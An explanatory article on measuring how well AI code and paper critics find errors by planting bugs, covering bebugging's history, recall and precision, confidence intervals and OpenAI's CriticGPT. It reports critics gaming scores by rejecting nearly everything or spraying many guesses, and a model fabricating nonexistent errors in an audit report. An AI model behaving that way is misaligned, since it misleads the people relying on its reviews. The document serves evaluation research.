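# Planted bugs and errors as ground truth for scoring critics

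## Why plant errors in order to score a critic?

A critic is a person or a model that reads a piece of work, such as a computer program, a mathematical solution or a scientific paper, and reports its errors. The model is usually a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT. As these models produce more of the world's code and prose, developers also hand more of the checking to models, and they need to know how well those models find errors. One common way to measure this is to put errors into a piece of work on purpose, record them, and count how many the critic reports. Software engineers have known this method since the 1970s, and OpenAI used it to train and test CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looks for mistakes in ChatGPT's code.

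### A worked example

Here is a short Python function. The text in triple quotation marks is its specification, a description of what the function should do.

```python
def moving_average(values, width):
    """Return the mean of every run of `width` consecutive values."""
    means = []
    for start in range(len(values) - width):
        window = values[start:start + width]
        means.append(sum(window) / width)
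    return means
```

The list 2, 4, 6, 8 contains three pairs of neighbours, with means 3, 5 and 7. Given that list and a width of 2, the function returns only 3 and 5, because its loop runs `len(values) - width` times instead of `len(values) - width + 1`.

Suppose that the author wrote the line correctly, and a colleague then deleted the `+ 1` and noted that the loop now ends one step early and drops the last mean. Her deletion is a planted error (in code, a planted bug), which is an error that someone adds to a piece of work on purpose, recording where and what it is. She is the inserter, a role that a rule-based program or a language model can also fill. Editing existing work in this way is tampering. Her note is the reference bug, the description she will later check each critique against. The function before her edit is the clean twin.

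If the author had forgotten the `+ 1`, the function would look the same, but the mistake would be a natural error, meaning an unintentional one. Programmers do forget a `+ 1` at boundaries, so this planted bug is a fair imitation. It is much less obvious that a few hundred planted bugs, taken together, would resemble a few hundred natural errors.

Two critics who don't know about the deletion read the tampered function, and each writes a critique, a report of the errors it found. Critic A writes that the loop stops one step early, so the mean 7 never appears in the example above. Critic B writes that the slice on the fifth line will run past the end of the list and crash the program, and that a width of 0 leads to a division by zero.

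Critic A's report matches the reference bug. Critic B's complaint about the slice is a false alarm, a reported problem that does not exist. The loop never gets that close to the end of the list, and Python would return a shorter slice if it did. A critic also raises a false alarm when it judges correct work to be wrong, as critic B would if it rejected the clean twin over the slice. The complaint about a width of 0 is harder to classify. The function does fail on that input, but so does the clean twin, and the specification doesn't cover that case, so readers will disagree about whether it is an error or a quibble.

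Recall is the share of the known errors that the critic reports, which is one out of one for critic A and none out of one for critic B. Precision is the share of the critic's reported problems that are real. It is one out of one for critic A and either a half or zero for critic B, depending on whether the width of 0 counts as a real problem. Measuring recall requires only the list of known errors and a decision on whether each one appears in the critique. Measuring precision also requires someone to investigate every other complaint.

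Neither fraction means much alone, because a critic that objects to everything has perfect recall. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model read scientific programs eight times each, looking for faults. The model raised a blocking objection in at least one reading of 87.7% of the defective programs, but it did the same for 68.7% of the correct ones. Some objections were that a program written for one step of a problem did not solve the whole problem. When Dong reworded the task to focus on the single step, the share of correct programs that drew a blocking objection fell to 36.0%, and recall fell to 72.8%, on the same code.

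### The missing list of errors

Recall is the share of all errors that a critic finds, so calculating it requires a full list of the errors. A patient reader can compile that list for a seven-line function, but nobody can for a long program or a difficult proof, and anyone who could do so reliably would have little need for the critic.

Code review in software projects gives some idea of how much careful readers miss. In most projects, a developer submits a change as a "pull request", and colleagues review it before the project merges it into the main code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, searched the histories of popular open-source projects for bugs and found that reviewers had caught 49.7% of them before the merge, while 50.3% surfaced only afterwards. The split depends on how the researchers filtered their data and will vary with how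 thoroughly a project reviews its code. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered, which reviewers missed too.

As models improve, it gets harder to compile a list of the errors in their work. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as the model becomes more accurate, so the people paid to rate its answers have more trouble spotting them. Time and experience help only up to a point. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), the contractors who reviewed short pieces of ChatGPT's code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on a typical critique, but some still lacked knowledge the task required, such as familiarity with a particular software library.

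### Why preference ratings do not solve the problem

McAleese and colleagues built their experiments around planted bugs partly because they distrusted another way of scoring critics, which is to show people several critiques of the same work and ask which is best. That method works without a list of the errors, and AI companies already collect judgements of this kind on chatbot answers.

The first worry is that style will sway the rater. Critic B's report lists two problems and critic A's lists one, and the word "crash" sounds alarming, so a hurried rater could well prefer B's. A rater who doesn't know how Python treats a slice that runs past the end of a list would also have to look it up to tell that the complaint is false. Missed errors are the biggest problem. If neither critic had noticed the missing mean, the rater would probably have missed it too and picked a winner between two failed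 critiques. Many answers also contain no serious error, and comparing critiques of those reveals little about which critic can find one.

Even a well-informed rater can find it hard to choose between a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim and one that makes two accurate quibbles. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked raters separately whether a critique caught one particular bug specified beforehand, whether it missed anything clear and severe, whether it contained quibbles or invented problems, and how good it was overall. Raters agreed more on the question about the specified bug than on the others. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better for ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings, but agreed much more for code with a planted bug and a written description of it. The two sets of code also differed in other ways, so the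 comparison does not isolate the effect of the description, but the likely reason is that "Did the critic notice that the last mean is missing?" is close to a question of fact. OpenAI also had the person who planted a bug compare the critiques, and that person could easily tell which ones had caught it.

Using human reviewers' comments as the answer key has a similar defect. Yang and colleagues point out that some comments are quibbles that the code's author accepted to avoid an argument. Reviewers also overlook valid points, so a critic that reports a real bug the reviewer missed is marked down for it.

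### Three sources of known errors

Researchers can't get a complete list of errors, so they use a partial list in which every entry is certain, or nearly certain, to be a real error. They build it by planting errors, collecting natural errors that someone has already found, or running tests and recording the failures.

Planting makes known errors easy to supply. An inserter can put an error into any piece of work, however long, and knows exactly where it is without knowing anything about the errors already there. But planted errors are less realistic, because the inserter decides what kind of mistake goes in. McAleese and colleagues compared the bugs their contractors planted with natural bugs that earlier raters had spotted in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, which is unsurprising because the instructions asked for subtle bugs.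 The researchers listed the difference from natural model errors as a key limitation of their work.

Known natural errors avoid that objection because real authors made them. But somebody has already found them, so any collection of them favours errors that are possible, and perhaps easy, to find. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects, half based on bugs that reviewers caught before the merge and half on bugs found later. They checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 valid. The best critic they tried, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, listed 79.6% of the bugs caught before the merge among its five most serious findings, but only 64.2% of those found later. All ten models in the comparison did worse on the later group. The code changes in the two groups may differ in other ways too, so ease of detection may not explain the whole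 gap. But if bugs that reviewers missed are also harder for models to find, then bugs that everybody has missed are presumably harder still, and no collection of known natural errors contains any of those.

Tests can catch some errors that no reader has noticed. Researchers run a program on inputs with known expected outputs and mark it as defective if any output doesn't match. The test suite acts as the oracle, which is whatever decides whether a piece of work is wrong. A simulation or an expert can also be the oracle. However, a failed test is not always the author's error. For example, `moving_average` might fail a hidden test that expects an empty list for a width of 0, even though nobody told the author that it should return one.

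Cases like this can make up a large part of what a critic appears to miss. Dong had one model write solutions to small Python exercises and kept 110 that passed the tests shown to the model but failed a hidden set. A critic from another company, after eight readings of each, objected to 30.0% of these and to 16.0% of a set of correct solutions. Across three groups of critics, 57 of the 110 drew no objection at all, and for 44 of those 57 the exercise's wording did not settle what the hidden test required. The figure of 44 should be treated with caution because two language models made the classification after the results were in, one of them was the agent that had run the study, and they had earlier sorted the same cases differently. If it is roughly right, much of the critic's poor recall reflects gaps in the exercises. Planting avoids that problem as long as the inserter breaks something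 the specification clearly requires.

### Radar screens and bebugging

The idea of planting bugs in programs comes from Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about the working habits of programmers and called it "bebugging" in *The psychology of computer programming* (1971). Some accounts date the book to 1970, but Weinberg's *Out of Print Books by Gerald M. Weinberg* and the Computer History Museum's catalogue both give 1971.

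Weinberg's model was SAGE, the American air-defence system of the Cold War, whose operators sat for long shifts at radar screens, watching for unidentified aircraft that almost never came. Performance tests had shown that such operators stay alert only if something happens now and then, so the system put artificial aircraft on the screen. Because it controlled these false signals, it could also count how many each operator noticed. Weinberg proposed doing the same with programmers. A system would insert random errors into a program, record their location and nature, and hide the record from the programmer. His success in finding them would be used to estimate how fast he was finding the unknown errors.

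Weinberg saw planted bugs mainly as a way to train and motivate programmers, and also as a way to evaluate them. He thought that people test their own programs too confidently, and that a programmer who knows the code contains errors he did not put there has a much stronger motive to look. The book's index, which a later publisher, Dorset House, has put online, lists the same page for bebugging, confidence in testing and the evaluation of programmers. Using planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain in a program came later, and the IBM researcher Harlan Mills described it in 1972.

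Weinberg also conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a computer can imitate an aircraft on a radar screen, where a real aircraft is only a spot of light.

Airports now use a scheme much like SAGE's, though its imitations are imperfect. Software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, partly to keep security staff attentive and partly to score them. At many airports in the European Union, staff who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something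 implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items lying loose in a tray and 8% for bags and suitcases.

The researchers concluded that the scheme still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. That seems fair for keeping screeners alert, but it is less reassuring for the scores. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of the projected threats, and we can't tell from the realism ratings alone how many of those they recognised as weapons and how many as fakes. Real bombs turn up far too rarely to check the scores against.

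A critic's score on planted errors, such as a `+ 1` that someone deliberately deleted, is useful only if finding planted errors is evidence of finding natural ones. At the least, a critic that finds more of the planted errors than its rival must also find more of the natural ones. For the percentage itself to serve as an estimate, the critic must find about the same share of natural errors as of planted ones.

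## How is a critic's score calculated from planted errors?

For example, in a test with 200 planted bugs, an inserter edits 200 Python functions, once each, and writes a reference description of each bug. The test's designers confirm that each edit breaks its function, collect a critique of each edited function, and decide whether the critique reports the bug described. All of these steps leave room for judgement. The critic's score is then the number of bugs it found divided by 200.

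### Confirming that each edit breaks something

An inserter can change the text of a program without changing what it does. In the correct version of `moving_average`, someone might replace `sum(window) / width` with `sum(window) / len(window)`. For any positive width, every window contains `width` values, so the results stay the same. A critic that finds nothing wrong with this edit is right, but it loses a point if the designers recorded the edit as a bug.

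The usual safeguard is to run both versions on the same tests and keep the pair only if the clean version passes and the tampered version fails. Even this check can let a false bug through. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) applied it to small hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and kept 120 pairs of correct and faulty designs. Most of the faults were errors that language models had made on their own, but the check works the same way for planted ones. Six of the "faulty" designs turned out to have no logical error. Three of those six contained a time delay, so their correct outputs arrived too late for the test's fast clock. The six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that twelve language models had apparently missed.

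Scientific papers have no test suite, so people have to check whether planted errors are real. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had two language models rewrite passages of machine-learning papers to undermine a central claim. The researchers then checked 59 errors from each model and judged 53 from one and 57 from the other to be real. The rest only restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already admitted. If a tenth of the planted "errors" are not real errors, a perfect critic scores about 90%.

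### Matching a critique to the reference bug

The number of errors a critic is allowed to report affects its score. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) had financial experts insert one inconsistency into each of 500 long documents, then asked models to list every inconsistency they found. A model limited to one answer might have reported a mistake that was already in the document instead of the planted one.

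The designers then compare each claim in the critique with the reference bug. Comparing locations takes the least effort. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) count a claim as a match if it names the right file, a place within five lines of the bug and a compatible type of error. This rule settled about 70% of their cases, and a language model judged the ambiguous remainder.

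*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses a points system to match a critic's claims to planted errors. A language model planted 150 errors, five in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. A claim earns three points for identifying the exact line of a planted error, or one point for a line within five of it. It earns up to four more for sharing keywords with the reference, and one for identifying the right type of error. A claim with at least two points matches the error, and each planted error counts only once per critique.

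Under these rules, a critic of the tampered `moving_average` could complain that `start` is a poor variable name, point to the line with the loop, and get credit for finding the missing `+ 1`. Song acknowledges that a location alone can earn a match and did not check the matches by hand. Keyword matching may also have given correct claims too few points, because Song's reference descriptions were in Korean and some critiques were in English.

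A reader who understands both texts avoids most of these mistakes. The reader can be a person, as in the critique-bug inclusion ratings that McAleese and colleagues collected, or another language model. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected natural bugs that developers had later fixed. They gave a model judge pairs of bug descriptions with the relevant code and asked it whether fixing one bug would also fix the other. They tested the judge on findings for which experts had identified 67 true matches. In each of five runs, it recognised 65 or 66 of these and added at most one false match.

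Model judges agree with human annotators more closely when they decide whether a comment hit a specific defect than when they grade the comment's quality. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges scored between 0.67 and 0.73 when checking for a specific defect and between 0.55 and 0.60 when grading quality.

### How far to trust the number

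Suppose that the critic reports 150 of the 200 planted bugs. Its recall is 150/200, or 0.75. A different 200 bugs from the same inserter would have given a slightly different result, so designers report a range of plausible values, usually a 95% Wilson interval. It contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

|0.75 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200).

Wilson's interval here runs from 0.69 to 0.80. A simpler formula, which puts the observed 0.75 in place of *p* under the root, gives 0.69 to 0.81. The two differ more when the score is near 0 or 1. For a critic that finds all 200 bugs, the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the critic could never miss a bug, while Wilson's runs from 0.98 to 1.

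Both formulas treat the 200 results as independent, which is reasonable when each bug is in its own program. Suppose instead that the inserter planted five bugs in each of 40 programs. The critic will probably catch or miss several of a program's bugs together, depending on whether it understands what the program is for. If it always found all five or none, the test would contain only 40 independent results.

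Statisticians estimate the loss of information by dividing the number of bugs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of bugs per program and ρ is the correlation between results within a program. ρ is 0 when the results are unrelated and 1 when the critic catches either all of a program's bugs or none. With five bugs per program and ρ at 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so the 200 bugs carry as much information as 91 independent ones and the interval widens to 0.65–0.83. Song avoided the problem by averaging the results within each of the 30 pieces of work and running the significance tests on those averages.

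A critic's output also varies from run to run. In Song's experiment, the model that had written the material reviewed it three times in fresh sessions and matched 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. The third run's match rate of 0.19 is well outside the first run's Wilson interval of 0.30 to 0.45. Song could not check these records against the model's original output, so some of the spread may come from poor record-keeping, but a single run is clearly a weak basis for a score.

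### Comparing two critics

Two critics should review the same planted bugs so that neither gets an easier set. For example, critic C might find 150 of the 200 bugs and critic D might find 136.

| | D finds the bug | D misses the bug |
|---|---|---|
| **C finds the bug** | 126 | 24 |
| **C misses the bug** | 10 | 40 |

McNemar's test uses only the 34 bugs that one critic found and the other missed, because the 126 that both found and the 40 that both missed don't show which critic is better. If the critics were equally good, each of the 34 would be as likely to be found by C as by D, like a coin toss. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 about 2.4% of the time, so C is probably better at finding this inserter's bugs. A test that treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of 200 bugs would give about 12%, because it would allow for differences between the sets,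 when in fact both critics reviewed the same bugs.

McNemar's test also assumes independent items, so Mahmud, who used it to compare results on the same hardware designs, kept only one pair per design.

### What recall leaves out

A critic that rejects everything gets a recall of 1.0 on a yes/no test, and some models come close to doing this. *TREAT* (2025) tested models on pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw patched, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called both functions vulnerable in 72.4% of the pairs.

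A critic that must list specific errors gains nothing by rejecting everything, but it can raise its score by listing more of them. If any claim within five lines of the bug counted as a match, each claim would cover eleven lines, and a critic could get full marks on a 100-line program without reading it by making ten evenly spaced claims. To prevent this, Xi and colleagues allowed each model at most ten excerpts per paper, ranked by importance, and limited the length of each excerpt.

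Even with a cap on guesses, the score depends on how high the cap is. In *FLAWS*, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 19.2% of the planted errors with its top three excerpts and 39.1% with all ten. Grok 4 and DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 tied at 16.3% with three excerpts, but with ten, DeepSeek's model found 35.2% and Grok 23.4%.

A critic that reports more bugs can also find more real ones. When Paina and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort, the number of bugs it reported rose from 2,027 to 6,636, and its recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The share of its reports that matched a known bug stayed near 7%, but it should have fallen if the model had been adding guesses at random. Someone still has to read the roughly 4,600 extra reports, and recall does not account for that work.

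### Clean twins

Pairing each faulty version with a clean one exposes a critic that objects to everything. The critic judges each version without knowing about the other. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) lists four possible results for a pair. The critic can reject only the faulty version (the correct result), reject both, accept both, or reject only the clean version. A critic that always answers "buggy" never gets a pair right, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of pairs right on average.

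Mahmud's results show how much it adds to test critics on correct designs as well as faulty ones. With the six false bugs removed, GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty hardware designs and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 0.9%, so on recall alone they look about equally good. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, against 5.3% for Gemini. Such tendencies don't carry over reliably between kinds of work. GPT-4.1 judged only 40.4% of the hardware pairs correctly, but 90.8% of the pairs of functions in *TREAT*.

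Researchers usually report the share of clean twins that a critic rejects, because precision, the share of its rejections that are correct, depends on how much of the work contains errors. In a test where half the designs are faulty, about 63% of GPT-4.1's rejections would be correct. If only one in ten were faulty and GPT-4.1 behaved the same way, it would raise about 53 false alarms for every 10 faults it caught, and only 16% of its rejections would be correct.

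A verdict of "buggy" can also be right by accident. Someone who rejects the tampered `moving_average` because they wrongly believe the slice will crash has given the right verdict but missed the bug. Mahmud had the explanations for correct rejections checked, and some cited defects that did not exist. *Beyond True or False* (2026) therefore scored a correct verdict of "vulnerable" as a miss if the reasoning was wrong. In fewer than 30% of responses, the models reasoned correctly about both the flawed and the patched version of the same code.

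*SecVulEval* (2025) has an even stricter rule for critics that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. The critic must point to the vulnerable statements and explain them correctly, and may include at most two unrelated statements. Models often flagged the right function but missed the real flaw.

### Errors that were already there

A clean twin lacks the planted error but may contain natural ones. Suppose a critic makes five claims about a tampered paper. One describes the planted error, three describe natural errors, and one is false. The critic's true precision is four out of five, but scoring against the list of planted errors gives one out of five, because the three correct claims about natural errors are counted as false.

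Critics often report real errors that nobody planted. Lovering and colleagues had GPT-5 look for inconsistencies in 50 research papers with no planted errors, and judged 136 of its 196 reports to be genuine. A list of planted errors would have contained none of them. In *PROBE*, no model's precision against the list of known bugs exceeded 8.1%, but a panel of language models examined a sample of the reports that matched nothing on the list and judged 84% to be real bugs. A person who graded some of the same reports agreed with the panel on most of them.

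Song counted every unmatched claim as a false alarm, which gave GPT-5.4 a precision of 28.6%. Since nobody checked the unmatched claims, that figure is a lower limit, assuming the matches are right. Any measure that includes precision, such as F1, the average of precision and recall that many benchmarks report, has the same weakness.

Recall does not have this problem, as long as the critic can list everything it finds. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of code review, calls recall the "known-defect detection rate" because the code may also contain errors that nobody has listed. Natural errors can still lower recall when the critic has a limited number of guesses, because it may use a guess on one of them instead of on the planted error. Xi and colleagues used only papers accepted at a leading conference, hoping that these would contain fewer natural errors.

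Even experts find it hard to judge the unmatched claims. When Lovering and colleagues had financial experts grade GPT-5's reports on financial documents, the experts initially agreed on only 58.8% of the reports and settled the rest by discussion.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, found a different kind of false alarm. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a change that reversed the meaning of a claim (such as "robust" to "fragile"), and an absurdity (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then scored Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on how many of the errors it found in 60 of the papers.

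| Papers per request | Planted errors | Found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42–75% |
| 8 | 144 | 4 | 2.8% | 1–7% |

In the large batches, the model mostly reported things that were not in the papers. For example, it gave page numbers for "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", phrases that appear in none of them. A reader who had only the model's report could easily mistake it for a successful audit. These false alarms are easy to catch by searching the text for the phrase. But in one of the single-paper tests, the model reported six errors that nobody had planted. Only an expert could tell whether they were real mistakes in the original paper, and no expert checked.

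The sample is very small. The 50% comes from two papers, and the model found all three errors in one and none in the other. The researchers used one model on its free tier and scored one run at each size. The drop from 60% to 2.8% is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The model had to fetch each paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open many of them. Many of the planted errors were also the same, with "dolphin choir" making up 37 of the 60 absurdities.

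### Estimating how many natural errors remain

Harlan Mills's estimate of the natural bugs left in a program works as follows. Suppose that an inserter plants *S* bugs and a tester finds *s* of them, along with *n* of the program's unknown number *N* of natural bugs. If natural and planted bugs are equally easy to find, the tester has found the same share of each, so *n*/*N* = *s*/*S*. Rearranging gives

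*N* = *nS*/*s*.

Suppose a tester finds 80 of 100 planted bugs, along with 40 natural bugs. The estimated total number of natural bugs, *N*, is then 40 × 100/80 = 50, which leaves ten unfound. The 40 must all be real, so someone has to check them, which a recall score doesn't require. If ten of them were false alarms, the estimate would fall to about 38.

The estimate assumes that planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find. If a tester finds 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 natural ones, this assumption gives a total of 50 natural bugs, with 10 remaining. But if natural bugs are half as likely to be found as planted ones, the tester caught only 40% of them, so the total is 100 and 60 remain. If they are 25% more likely to be found, the tester caught all of them and none remain. Sampling error has a smaller effect. The Wilson interval for finding 80 of 100 planted bugs is 0.71 to 0.87,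 which puts the estimated total between about 46 and 56.

Ecologists count animals in much the same way. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch 120 fish, of which 80 are marked. Two-thirds of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about two-thirds of all the fish in the lake, or 150 in total. Mills's program likewise contains 150 bugs, 100 planted and 50 natural. The general formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the number of animals caught both times. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the estimator, its use for counting software faults, and its bias in small samples. The marked fish come from the same lake as the unmarked ones, but planted bugs have a different source from natural bugs and may be easier or harder to find.

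Having two critics review the same program makes planting unnecessary. The first critic's findings take the place of the planted errors, and the second critic's findings are compared with them. The formula assumes that an error found by one critic is no more likely than any other to be found by the second, but some errors are easier for everyone to find. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total number of errors too low. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists variants of the method that allow bugs to differ in difficulty.

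Song's data can test the formula because the true number of planted errors is known. One critic matched 56 of the 150 errors, another matched 64, and 35 were the same. The formula gives 56 × 64/35, or about 102, which is a third too low. Mills's method avoids this bias because it needs only one critic, and differences in difficulty don't matter if the planted bugs have the same mixture of easy and hard ones as the natural bugs. Researchers can weight planted errors by type to bring the mixtures closer, but they first have to find out which errors people and models make naturally.

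## How did OpenAI use bugs planted by people to train and test CriticGPT?

OpenAI trained CriticGPT mostly on planted bugs and tested it on both planted and natural ones, so the project was an early check on whether skill at finding planted bugs carries over to natural ones. The models belong to the GPT-4 generation, which newer models have overtaken, so the numbers are of historical interest. The approach grew out of an earlier OpenAI experiment with flawed summaries.

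### Summaries with deliberate flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise short summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. One critique was that a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom when it was a video game.

Saunders and colleagues then asked people to list as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model and found about 50% more flaws. However, the longer lists don't prove that these people read more carefully, because a person may accept a plausible complaint about a good summary. The researchers had no independent way to tell whether the extra flaws were real.

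The researchers planted errors by having the people who wrote honest summaries also write misleading ones, each with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. These writers recorded each flaw and later checked whether other readers had found it. Readers working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and those who saw the model's critiques found it 45% of the time, with a standard error of five percentage points on each figure. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones to be valid, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

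The readers also reported valid flaws that the writers had left in their own paragraphs by accident, besides the one they set out to plant.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) tested critiques on summaries, but acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one, which leaves a critic little room to help. Saunders and colleagues also pointed out that a model trained only to imitate human critiques is unlikely to write one that no person would have written. CriticGPT's developers moved to ChatGPT's code, which was harder material, and to a training method that rewards good critiques instead of copying existing ones.

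### Tampering with the code

McAleese and colleagues took questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data. They selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. Contractors who normally rated ChatGPT's answers then added subtle bugs to the code.

In the paper's illustration, a user wants a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

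```python
# ChatGPT's version
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# after tampering
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Both versions of `n_lists(3)` display as `[[], [], []]`, but the tampered version returns the same list three times, so adding a 7 to the first list adds it to all three. The contractor explains this in a short note, as if they had caught the bug while reviewing someone else's code, and the note becomes the reference bug.

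Both versions would pass a test that compared only the returned values. Only a test that then changed one of the lists would expose the bug, so the usual check, which keeps an edit only if it makes a test fail, could easily have rejected this example. OpenAI relied on the contractors to judge what counted as a bug, which made it possible to include errors like this one but also meant that the contractors could make mistakes.

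Contractors had to plant bugs that were hard to find. They checked each bug against a language-model critic, which had to miss it in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found the bug all three times, they planted a trickier one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers. The team updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

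This kind of filter lowers the score of whichever critic does the filtering. If a critic catches a bug with probability *q* on each of three independent attempts, it misses the bug at least once with probability 1 − *q*³. A bug that it catches 90% of the time therefore passes the filter 27% of the time, while one that it catches 30% of the time passes 97% of the time. If contractors came up with equal numbers of the two, the critic would catch 60% of all these bugs, but only 43% of the ones that pass the filter.

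### Ranking the critiques

The contractor who planted a bug then compared four critiques of the tampered code. A model wrote three, and the fourth was the contractor's own note, which the researchers called the "gold" critique.

The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions. For the planted bug, 1 meant that the critique had definitely missed it, 4 that the contractor was unsure, and 7 that the critique had definitely included it. McAleese and colleagues called this rating critique-bug inclusion, or CBI. Contractors who had planted several bugs rated each one separately. The other questions covered missed problems, quibbles, invented problems, wordiness and overall quality. More experienced colleagues rechecked a random sample of the work, a median of 14% per contractor.

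Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than other people did, though some judged a model's critique more helpful or more complete than their own. The bias toward their own critiques matters less for critique-bug inclusion (CBI), because the contractor knows exactly which bug to look for.

The researchers also collected ratings of critiques of unmodified code, which had no reference bug. They say tampered code made up the large majority of their training data. Dividing the total lengths in their data table by the average lengths gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, a smaller majority than they describe. The same calculation gives three model critiques for each tampered answer, as expected, and four for each unmodified one.

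### From ratings to a critic

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method it used for ChatGPT. It first trained a reward model to predict how highly contractors would rank a critique overall. It then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to adjust the critic in small steps so that its critiques earned higher scores from the reward model. The planted bugs affected training indirectly, by making it easier for contractors to correctly rank the critiques, and the reward model learned from those rankings.

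CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the comparison started from the same pre-trained model, but CriticGPT received less additional training.

The last step happens when the finished critic is in use. A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms, and the researchers wanted to control this balance without retraining the model. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, works as follows:

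1. The program makes the critic begin a comment by quoting a piece of the code, and collects four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes the critic add another comment to each of these two, again with four continuations each. It scores the eight results and keeps the best two.
4. After two more rounds like the third step, the program has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques to choose from.

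The program picks the critique with the highest total of

reward score + *L* × number of quoted passages,

where *L* sets the value of an extra comment. For example, suppose that a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four comments has a score of 0.7. With *L* at 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1. With *L* at 0.2, the longer one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. The researchers tried four values of *L*, which gave averages of two to five comments, and used the setting with four comments for most results. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant running the whole training process separately for each one.

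### Did tampering make the training better?

The researchers had people plant bugs because preference ratings of critiques are unreliable without a known bug, and because many ordinary answers contain no severe error. An existing collection of bugs would have solved some of these problems, but its code would have looked less like ChatGPT's.

Two results support the choice. One is that raters agreed more about CBI than about the other questions.

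Critics trained only on ratings of unmodified code did much worse than those trained with tampered code, on natural bugs as well as planted ones. This is the project's best evidence that planted bugs are useful for training, since they also helped critics with natural bugs. But the scores came from GPT-4, which the researchers had set up to imitate the human ratings, and the paper presents no human evaluation of these critics. The researchers suspect that raters' disagreements about unmodified code produced a worse reward model. Unmodified code may also have given the critics fewer serious bugs to learn from, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

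### Results on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of code. Human Inserted Bugs contains tampered answers held out of training. Human Detected Bugs contains ordinary ChatGPT answers with naturally occurring errors. An earlier rater had marked these answers down and clearly described what was wrong.

For both sets, contractors also wrote critiques. On the planted bugs, raters who did not know who or what had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which was prompted to write critiques but not specially trained to, caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

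The researchers read the human critiques to find out why. The main reason was that people working without a model's help made fewer comments. Gaps in their knowledge were the second reason, and the difficulty of the bugs was the third. The contractors were experienced programmers of the kind OpenAI normally hires, and the researchers thought some people could certainly beat the models.

A critic can raise its chance of matching the planted bug just by making more comments, so part of the models' lead may come from writing longer critiques. On both sets of code, the models raised many more quibbles and false alarms than people did. CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT, but the researchers still considered its rate quite high.

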